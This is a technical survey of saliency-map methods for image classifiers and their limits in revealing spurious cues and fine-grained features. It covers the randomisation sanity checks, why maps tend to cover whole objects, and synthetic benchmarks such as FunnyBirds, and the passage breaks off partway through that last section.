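# Limits of saliency methods in revealing spurious correlations and fine-grained image features

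## Saliency maps and spurious cues

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay on an image that gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to a classifier's output. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, for example whether a network that labels photographs of birds responds to the bird or to the sky behind it. The scores come from an attribution method, which computes the contributions of a model's inputs or internal features. Most widely used methods appeared between 2013 and 2018, when the leading image classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small learned filters.

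### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes an image $x$ as a list of pixel values and computes a score, or logit, $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually converts the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$.

Most attribution methods explain a class's score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*: the probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A typical map covers one image and one class, and purports to show how much each pixel added to or subtracted from the score $S_c(x)$. But a pixel's "contribution" has no agreed meaning for a function as complex as a neural network, and the methods differ mostly in what they measure instead.

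### Methods based on gradients

The oldest of the common methods uses the input gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value changes. Simonyan and colleagues computed it with one backward pass through the network and, since a colour pixel $(i,j)$ has three channels $k$, kept the largest magnitude of the three:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

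In this map, a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. The map therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which differs from how much each pixel contributes to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is much larger for the second investment, so an extra dollar is better invested there. But if $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000, the first investment accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for only \$10,000.

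Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the second kind of answer:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) observes that where black is coded as 0, black pixels always score zero, so the method never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

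Their own method addresses a different defect, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. They suspected that the gradient jumps about between images that look identical to a person, so they add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The result shows the average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image. Using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues offered the jumpy-gradient explanation as a conjecture and allowed that the sharpening might have other causes.

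Averaging nearby gradients does little for a score that has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of evidence (often plain black) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real image:

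$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change. In general, the pixel scores sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among pixels, since other paths from baseline to image give different scores with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural choice because it treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets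 of axioms that uniquely identify the method. The black ball remains a problem under any of these axioms, because with a black baseline $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel.

### Methods that change the backward pass

Guided Backpropagation starts from the same backward pass and alters it. Most convolutional networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. When the ordinary gradient travels back through such a unit, it stops if the unit received a negative value on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, stop it in a second case as well, when the signal coming back is itself negative. If $z$ is what the unit received and $R^{(l+1)}$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the rule is

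$$R^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{(l+1)} > 0] \cdot R^{(l+1)}$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only pathways that push the output up survive. The maps are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to hand out. The output unit begins with relevance equal to its own score; each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent forward, until the shares reach the pixels. With $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$, a common version of the rule is

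$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hj} + \epsilon_j}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is a small term, with the same sign as the sum beside it, that prevents division by zero. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, but they are frank that this does not make a decomposition unique or even meaningful. One of their examples conserves the total perfectly while giving every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so that no pixel ever counts against it. The method is also less distinct from its rivals than its derivation suggests. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks built from ReLUs, with bias terms counted,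 the rule above reduces to gradient times input as $\epsilon_j$ shrinks to zero.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. A late convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern responds at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, use that average as the weight of the feature map, and keep the positive part of the weighted sum:

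$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

A high value marks a location where the network responds strongly to patterns that favour the class. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

### Methods that alter the image

Perturbation methods hide or change regions and record what happens to the output. They need no access to the inside of the model. The simplest, occlusion, goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered portions of the input in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find which parts of a scene mattered to the classification. The score of a region $r$ is the drop that follows when a neutral value, such as grey or zero, replaces it:

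$$R_r = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[r = 0]})$$

Occlusion is as close to a direct experiment as any of the methods, but its results can depend on how the image is covered. Ancona and colleagues found that the map changed with the size of the patch and highlighted the main subject only when the patches were large. A picture with a grey square in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

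LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides many regions in random combinations and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the outputs:

$$\arg\min_{g} \; L(S_c, g, \mathrm{pert}(x)) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathrm{pert}(x)$ is the set of altered images, $L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier's outputs on them, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Each region's score is its weight in $g$. For example, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) cut each image into 50 segments and fitted the simple model to 1,000 samples in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

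SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Imagine switching on the $n$ regions of an image one at a time, starting from the baseline. The Shapley value of region $i$ is the change in score when it comes on, averaged over every possible order $\pi$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ S_c(x_{B_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}}) - S_c(x_{B_i(\pi)}) \right]$$

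where $B_i(\pi)$ is the set of regions that came on before $i$. The number of orders is astronomical for any real image, so in practice SHAP samples.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in 2018, multiplies the image by $N$ random masks $m_j$ and averages the masks, each weighted by the output it produced:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[m]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot m_j)\, m_j(i)$$

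A pixel gets a high value if the classifier tended to give the class a high output when that pixel was visible. (RISE normally takes the probability as its output.)

These definitions can disagree even when the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with both baselines at zero, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which determines the output because it is smaller, while the Shapley rule splits the credit equally. The researchers concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

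### Spurious cues and where they sit

A spurious cue is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A core feature belongs to the object or condition that the label names. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, every bird in a training set appears against a blue sky, so a model can learn to associate blue sky with the class "bird". The sky is a spurious cue, and the beak and wings are core features. In a less obvious case from medicine, Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays used patient and hospital variables, including the scanner model. The core feature is the break in the bone. Such shortcuts do not lower accuracy on test images from the same source, so people use saliency maps to look for them.

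To judge whether a saliency map can reveal a spurious cue, it is most useful to know where in the image the cue sits. Some cues occupy their own region, such as the sky behind a bird, the snow behind a wolf, or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Others, such as colour, texture and shape, share their pixels with the object. Any of these co-located attributes can be spurious, as when all the cars of one make in a training set happen to be red. Blur, compression artefacts and the noise of a particular scanner extend across the whole image.

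Location matters because a saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. It assigns one number to each pixel or region, so it cannot separate the colour, texture and shape found there. If a classifier recognises robins by the red of the breast, a perfect map would highlight the breast, but it would look the same if the classifier relied on the texture of the feathers there or the curve of the outline. Gradient methods initially produce a separate value for each colour channel, but Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest of the three and Shrikumar and colleagues summed them, so the final map does not distinguish the channels. For a cue such as blur, even a correct map would have no boundary for a viewer to notice.

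Recent surveys also distinguish where a model looks from what it recognizes there. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, describe saliency maps as answering "Where does the model look?" and list as a limitation that a map does not show whether the model has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area". Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, separate explanations that locate regions from explanations that name semantic concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods exposed a background cue they had planted, they were careful to describe this as success with a "spatial" spurious correlation.

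People usually consult a saliency map to learn either whether a model uses something outside the object or what it uses about the object itself. A map is the right kind of tool for the first question, because the answer is a location. The second question is partly about locations, such as the beak or the wing, and partly about properties, such as the beak's colour or shape. A map cannot show which properties the model uses, however well the saliency method works.

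### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Both questions assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to a person. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely. This bias is especially awkward for spurious cues, because a map that highlights the bird looks right even when it is wrong and the model has learned the sky. Smilkov and colleagues inspected their maps partly for visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall "only on the object of interest, not the background". A faithful map of a model that relies on the background would fail that inspection.

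Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a saliency map can look plausible without reflecting what the model has learned. They found that common saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains the model should degrade as the learned weights are lost. Input gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed practically the same throughout. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The signs of their scores were soon scrambled, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because both methods multiply by the image itself.

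In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced sensible-looking explanations of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than chance. Only two of the methods passed both tests in full.

The weight test has since become routine for newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), and finds that the maps change greatly when the weights are randomized. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A map can pass the test and still put its highest scores in the wrong place. To catch that error, an experimenter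 has to know beforehand what the model relies on.

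## Why saliency maps tend to cover whole objects

If a network identifies a bird by its beak alone, its saliency map will often highlight the head and much of the body as well. This can happen for several unrelated reasons. Some methods work on a grid too coarse to isolate a beak. Others reproduce the outlines in the photograph almost regardless of what the network has learned. Maps for similar classes share most of their highlights, and some common ways of scoring maps favour those that fill the object. The tendency is not universal, since researchers who use saliency maps to outline objects complain that the highlights cover too little.

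### The size of the grid

Grad-CAM is one of several methods that produce class activation maps (CAMs), which are weighted sums of a layer's feature maps. These methods normally use the last convolutional layer, whose features are closest to the class decision. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of that layer's feature maps as 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, they are 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the image.

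Consider a beak that measures 20 by 20 pixels. In the best case it falls inside a single cell, and only that cell responds. Software then enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the values at the nearest cell centres. If the active cell has the value 1 and its neighbours 0, a pixel at horizontal distance $u$ and vertical distance $v$ from the cell's centre receives

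$$M(u,v) = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{|u|}{32}\right) \cdot \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{|v|}{32}\right)$$

The value reaches zero 32 pixels from the centre in each direction, so the highlighted patch is 64 pixels wide and contains about 4,100 pixels, ten times as many as the beak. Much of the patch is faint, and only about 630 pixels are above half the maximum. But Selvaraju and colleagues used a cut-off of 15% of the maximum when they turned Grad-CAM maps into boxes, and about 2,300 pixels are above that level.

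The best case, where the beak falls inside a single cell, is also uncommon. A 20-pixel beak fits inside a 32-pixel cell at 13 of the 32 possible horizontal positions and 13 of the 32 vertical ones, so this happens about one time in six. If the beak sits on a corner where four cells meet and all four respond equally, the highlighted patch grows to 96 pixels across, enough to cover most of a bird 120 pixels long. Each cell also responds to pixels well outside its own square, because every earlier convolution mixes in neighbouring values.

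Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that Grad-CAM easily located the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but that the map was too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, and the product shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes. All the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues found the same insensitivity in Guided Grad-CAM, so the stripes in its map are weak evidence that the network used stripes.

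Perturbation methods also score images in coarse units. If LIME divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 50 segments (superpixels), the average segment has about 1,000 pixels, almost exactly the area of one ResNet-50 cell, and every pixel in it receives the same score. Segments follow colour boundaries, so a bright yellow beak may get its own segment, while a brown one may merge with the head. RISE makes each mask by enlarging a small random grid, typically 7 by 7, and shifting it by a random amount. The shifts keep the grid from showing in the averaged map, but a mask that hides the beak usually dims much of the head too.

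Vision transformers reduce the problem but don't remove it. A model that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches has a 14 by 14 grid. One active cell in that grid spreads over about 32 pixels, which is still wider than the beak.

### Maps that redraw the image

Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation give every pixel its own score, so the grid does not limit them. Some of these methods still draw the whole object. Guided Backpropagation does so because it largely reconstructs its input, as *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed.

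Their argument starts with a small network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, followed by a layer that computes the class scores, and all its weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. For a small patch $y$ of the image, Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters $w_i$ that responded to the patch, each multiplied by the positive part of the weight $V_i$ that connects it to the chosen class:

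$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

Random filters point in every direction, but the ones that respond to a patch lean towards it. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

With enough filters, the sum therefore approaches a multiple of the patch itself, and the patches together rebuild the image. The class affects the sum only through $\max(V_i, 0)$, which has the same positive average for every class, so the choice of class makes almost no difference. The plain gradient keeps the negative values of $V_i$, so positive and negative terms cancel and the map is noise, which accurately reflects that the network has learned nothing.

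The reconstruction depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimated that recovering the image closely takes at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In a network without convolutions, where each unit connects to every pixel, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes which patches remain in the map. Filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more, including much of the background. This leaves a clean drawing of the object, which is easy to mistake for a map of the evidence. To see which layers mattered, Nie and colleagues took VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, kept its trained convolutional layers and randomised the dense layers that turn features into class scores. The Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.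 They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly changed the Guided Backpropagation map. Across 10,000 images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than Guided Backpropagation maps did.

The plain gradient can also trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a final sum. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

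$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions of the filter, and $a$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a uniform area all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge some units switch state, the value changes, and a line appears in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

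Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, so the image itself can show up in the map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that, on VGG-19, the structure of a bird remained visible whichever layer was randomized. A variant that makes the classes compete for each pixel gave an almost blank map after the same randomization. The competition evidently removed much of the structure that came from the image alone.

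### The dispute over the randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their tests are unfit for debugging a model. Several later papers agree that a saliency map should depend on the model but dispute what the tests measure.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both a trained network and a random one. Similarity between the two maps is then weak evidence about the method. Photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, pose the same problem because they often show one centred object.

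They therefore built tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a designated group of classes determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passes by this standard. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and the tasks test only whether a method can choose between separate objects, not whether it can identify which part of the espresso cup mattered.

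The result is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues. Training on the paired images encouraged the convolutional layers to discard the baboon, and Guided Backpropagation reproduces whatever those layers keep. The method can therefore show that a network ignores an object, even though it produces nearly the same map for every class.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests can rank saliency methods in the wrong order. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, and recorded how far the network's output fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did. Yet Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three on the randomisation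 tests.

Part of the explanation is that noisy maps score well on the randomisation test. The test compares a method's maps before and after the network's weights change, and gives a higher score the less similar they are. Two unrelated patterns of noise have little similarity, so a method that ignored the network and returned random pixels would score very well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions and weakly to others, and strong responses tend to dominate the layers that follow. They prove a version of this for a single unit with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. The shape of a face or a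 fish can therefore persist in a map because the network still responds to it. Many networks also contain skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as pass or fail. They concede that blurring parts of an image also produces unnatural inputs, so their own measure is imperfect. The result also depends on how the comparison treats signs. Binder and colleagues report from earlier work that Integrated Gradients passes when positive and negative scores are kept apart. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. For methods that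 modify gradients, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats the combination of readable maps and insensitivity to weights as a key challenge.

The dispute makes failing a randomisation test a weaker reason to discard a method, but it gives less support for trusting the fine detail in Guided Backpropagation maps. Blurring a region of 8 or 15 pixels can show that the region matters, but these maps barely change from one class to another, so they cannot show which details favour a particular class.

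### Similar maps for different classes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two attention maps, one for evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and one for evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Both cover the dog, and neither shows why the network would prefer one label to the other.

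Saliency maps for different classes can look alike, which Rudin attributes to their tendency to highlight edges. She also criticises the habit of publishing a map only for the correct class. A reader who sees only the map for "husky" will probably find it convincing, but the map for "flute" looks much the same, and that answer is absurd. One photograph cannot establish how common the problem is, and some methods are more prone to it than others. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave almost identical maps for the two animals, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal each time.

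Grad-CAM has more trouble when the classes are similar. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2025) traces this to how the class score is computed. In many networks, the last layer averages each feature map $A^k$, multiplies the average by a weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$, and sums the results. When Grad-CAM is applied to these feature maps, it uses the same weights, up to a constant.

The feature maps depend only on the image, so two classes with similar weights get similar saliency maps. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. In a photograph of a grosbeak, the blue body raises the scores for both species, so their saliency maps are nearly identical. Both maps correctly show that the body contributes to the score, but this does little to explain why the network chose Blue Grosbeak over Grandala.

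Finer-CAM explains the difference between two scores instead. It replaces $S_c$ with $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison, so the weights become $w_k^c - \gamma w_k^d$. The subtraction largely cancels features that both species share, so the wings stand out. With $\gamma = 0$, the method reduces to Grad-CAM, whose map covers most of the bird. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes.

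The test masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much further the network's confidence fell for the correct class than for its closest rival. On a collection of 525 bird species, this gap was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The gain is modest, and the measure closely matches what Finer-CAM optimises. A standard deletion test, which tracks only the correct class, found almost no difference between the two methods. The networks used a visual backbone from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so the problem of shared features is not confined to older classifiers.

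### Scores that reward coverage

A method's designers need some way to show that its maps are good, and object outlines are a convenient reference because many datasets already include them. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU). If $M$ is the highlighted area and $O$ the object,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M \cup O|}$$

Suppose a bird covers 6,000 pixels, its beak covers 400 of them, and a classifier uses only the beak. If saliency maps are scored by their overlap with the whole bird, a map that correctly marks only the beak scores 400/6,000, or about 0.07, while a map that fills the whole bird scores 1.

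Selvaraju and colleagues used a test of this type, drawing a box around the largest highlighted area and applying the rules of the ImageNet localisation contest, which require an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's box. Grad-CAM got 56.5% of images wrong, compared with 61.1% for input gradients. The test is useful to someone who wants to find objects, but it creates the wrong incentive as a measure of faithfulness, because an accurate map of a small decisive part would usually count as an error.

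Other measures are more lenient. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point lies on the object, and an energy-based version measures how much of the map's total intensity falls inside the object's box. A map that highlights only the beak can score perfectly on both, but so can one that highlights only the tail or the whole bird. Zhang and colleagues used the energy-based version on photographs of 200 bird species, and Finer-CAM raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.582 to 0.629. This means that a smaller share of the map's intensity fell outside the box, not necessarily that the map highlighted the right feature of the bird.

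It is hard to say how much such scores have shaped the methods in use. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) cites a figure that only 21% of explainable AI papers report localisation metrics. Overlap scores can favour maps that cover objects, but given that figure, they are unlikely to be the main reason such maps are common.

### Maps that mark only a fragment

The strongest evidence against a general whole-object tendency comes from weakly supervised segmentation, where researchers train a model to outline objects using images that have labels but no outlines. A common approach uses a classifier's CAM as a first draft of the outline, but the CAM often covers only part of the object. Somani and Prasad describe maps that mark an aeroplane's wings but omit its body, or a bird's belly but omit its crown. Researchers call this partial activation and have developed many techniques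 to expand the draft.

It makes sense for a classifier to respond strongly to only part of an object. Wings may be enough to distinguish an aeroplane from a sofa, so the network doesn't need to respond strongly to the rest. A map that omits the fuselage may therefore explain the classification well, even though it outlines the aeroplane poorly.

Somani and Prasad compared several methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, using photographs of birds (CUB-200-2011) and everyday objects (Pascal VOC 2012). The table gives the average IoU between the thresholded maps and the object outlines. Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but weights each feature map by its measured effect on the output, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling.

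| Method | Unit of the map | IoU, birds | IoU, everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Coarse grid | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score-CAM | Grid | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | Patch | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| LIME | Superpixel | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| KernelSHAP | Superpixel | 0.31 | 0.40 |

A low IoU can mean that a map misses part of the object, spills into the background, or both. Somani and Prasad report that spill was often 30% or more for LIME and SHAP. Their figures for Grad-CAM are harder to interpret. They state that it covered only 50 to 60% of the object on average in the everyday photographs, but an IoU of 0.70 requires coverage of at least 70%, because IoU can never exceed coverage. The coverage figure uses outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and perhaps a different threshold, which may explain the gap. These figures do not show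 how much of an object a typical Grad-CAM map misses.

Object size probably explains some of the apparent conflict between coarse maps and partial ones. A bird 60 pixels long is smaller than the patch that a single ResNet-50 cell produces, so Grad-CAM can hardly highlight part of the bird without covering the rest. An aeroplane that fills the frame spans the full width of the grid, so Grad-CAM can highlight the wings alone, but it still cannot separate an engine from the piece of wing beside it.

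Guided Backpropagation and its relatives have the strongest tendency to cover whole objects, because they show an object's visible structure whatever its size. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also tend to cover whole objects when the display discards the signs of the scores, because the image is then visible in the map. Grad-CAM and other CAMs do so mainly for small objects and for classes that share most of their features. LIME, SHAP and occlusion more often highlight blocks that cross the object's boundary. Plain input gradients tend to give scattered points, which may trace edges but seldom fill an object.

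### Sharper class activation maps

Using an earlier layer gives a finer CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues note that shallow layers can have a grid of 56 by 56 cells for a 224-pixel image. Each cell then covers 4 by 4 pixels instead of 32 by 32, so a 20-pixel beak spans about five cells in each direction. But shallow layers respond to edges and textures mostly regardless of class, so their maps are noisy.

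Their method, RefineCAM, combines the layers by multiplication. It computes a CAM at a shallow layer $l$ and at selected deeper layers, enlarges all of them to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

When the layers' maps are multiplied, a pixel keeps a high value only if it has one in every map. The deep maps remove most of the clutter elsewhere in the image, and the shallow map adds detail within the region that remains, but it cannot restore anything that a deep map has left out. Because the finest detail comes from the layer that contains the least information about the class, a sharp boundary in the refined map may reflect an edge in the photograph more than the extent of the evidence for the class.

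Domeniconi and colleagues measured the improvement with a score of their own, ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left( \frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}} \right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is high if the map changes little when the method runs again on the image masked by that map. Complexity is the share of the image that the map highlights, so smaller maps score better. ROAD compares how much disturbing the highest-ranked pixels lowers the network's confidence with how much disturbing the lowest-ranked pixels lowers it.

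Refinement raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51 and the score of Score-CAM from 0.37 to 0.54 on 1,000 ImageNet images with the convolutional network ResNet-18. The scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.3. On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, refinement lowered the scores of four of the five CAM methods, including Grad-CAM++, which fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

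The comparison also has a weak baseline. The experiment compares each refined map with the same method's map from the shallowest layer, where CAMs are known to be noisy, rather than with the last-layer map that people normally use. It therefore shows that deep layers can clean up a shallow map, but not that the result is more faithful than an ordinary Grad-CAM map, which has a coarser grid. ARCC may also favour the refined maps simply because multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to shrink the highlighted area.

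Domeniconi and colleagues checked ARCC against images with a known answer. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, and trained networks to about 99% accuracy. Of the measures they compared, ARCC agreed best with the similarity between a map and the outline of the shape. But the reference was again the whole object, so if a network told a triangle from a circle by a single corner, as it might, a map that highlighted only that corner would score poorly.

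## Whether maps pick out the part that matters

A beak occupies its own pixels, so a map could in principle highlight the beak and nothing else on the bird. Checking such a map requires knowing how much the network relied on the beak. This cannot be measured cleanly in an ordinary photograph, because a grey square placed over the beak would be unlike the network's training images and could change the output by itself. Researchers have therefore made their own images, in which they can remove a part or confine all the useful information to one region.

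### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) renders 50 invented bird species in simple 3D graphics. Every bird has the same neutral body, to which the software attaches a beak (four kinds), eyes (three), wings (six), feet (four) and a tail (nine). Each species is one of the 2,592 possible combinations. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. The networks were trained on 50,000 images and tested on another 500.

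Because the scenes are rendered, the software can draw the same bird again without its beak. For half of the training images, it left out a random number of parts, from none to all five, so an incomplete bird resembles images the network was trained on. If the remaining parts fit several species, the image is labeled with all of them.

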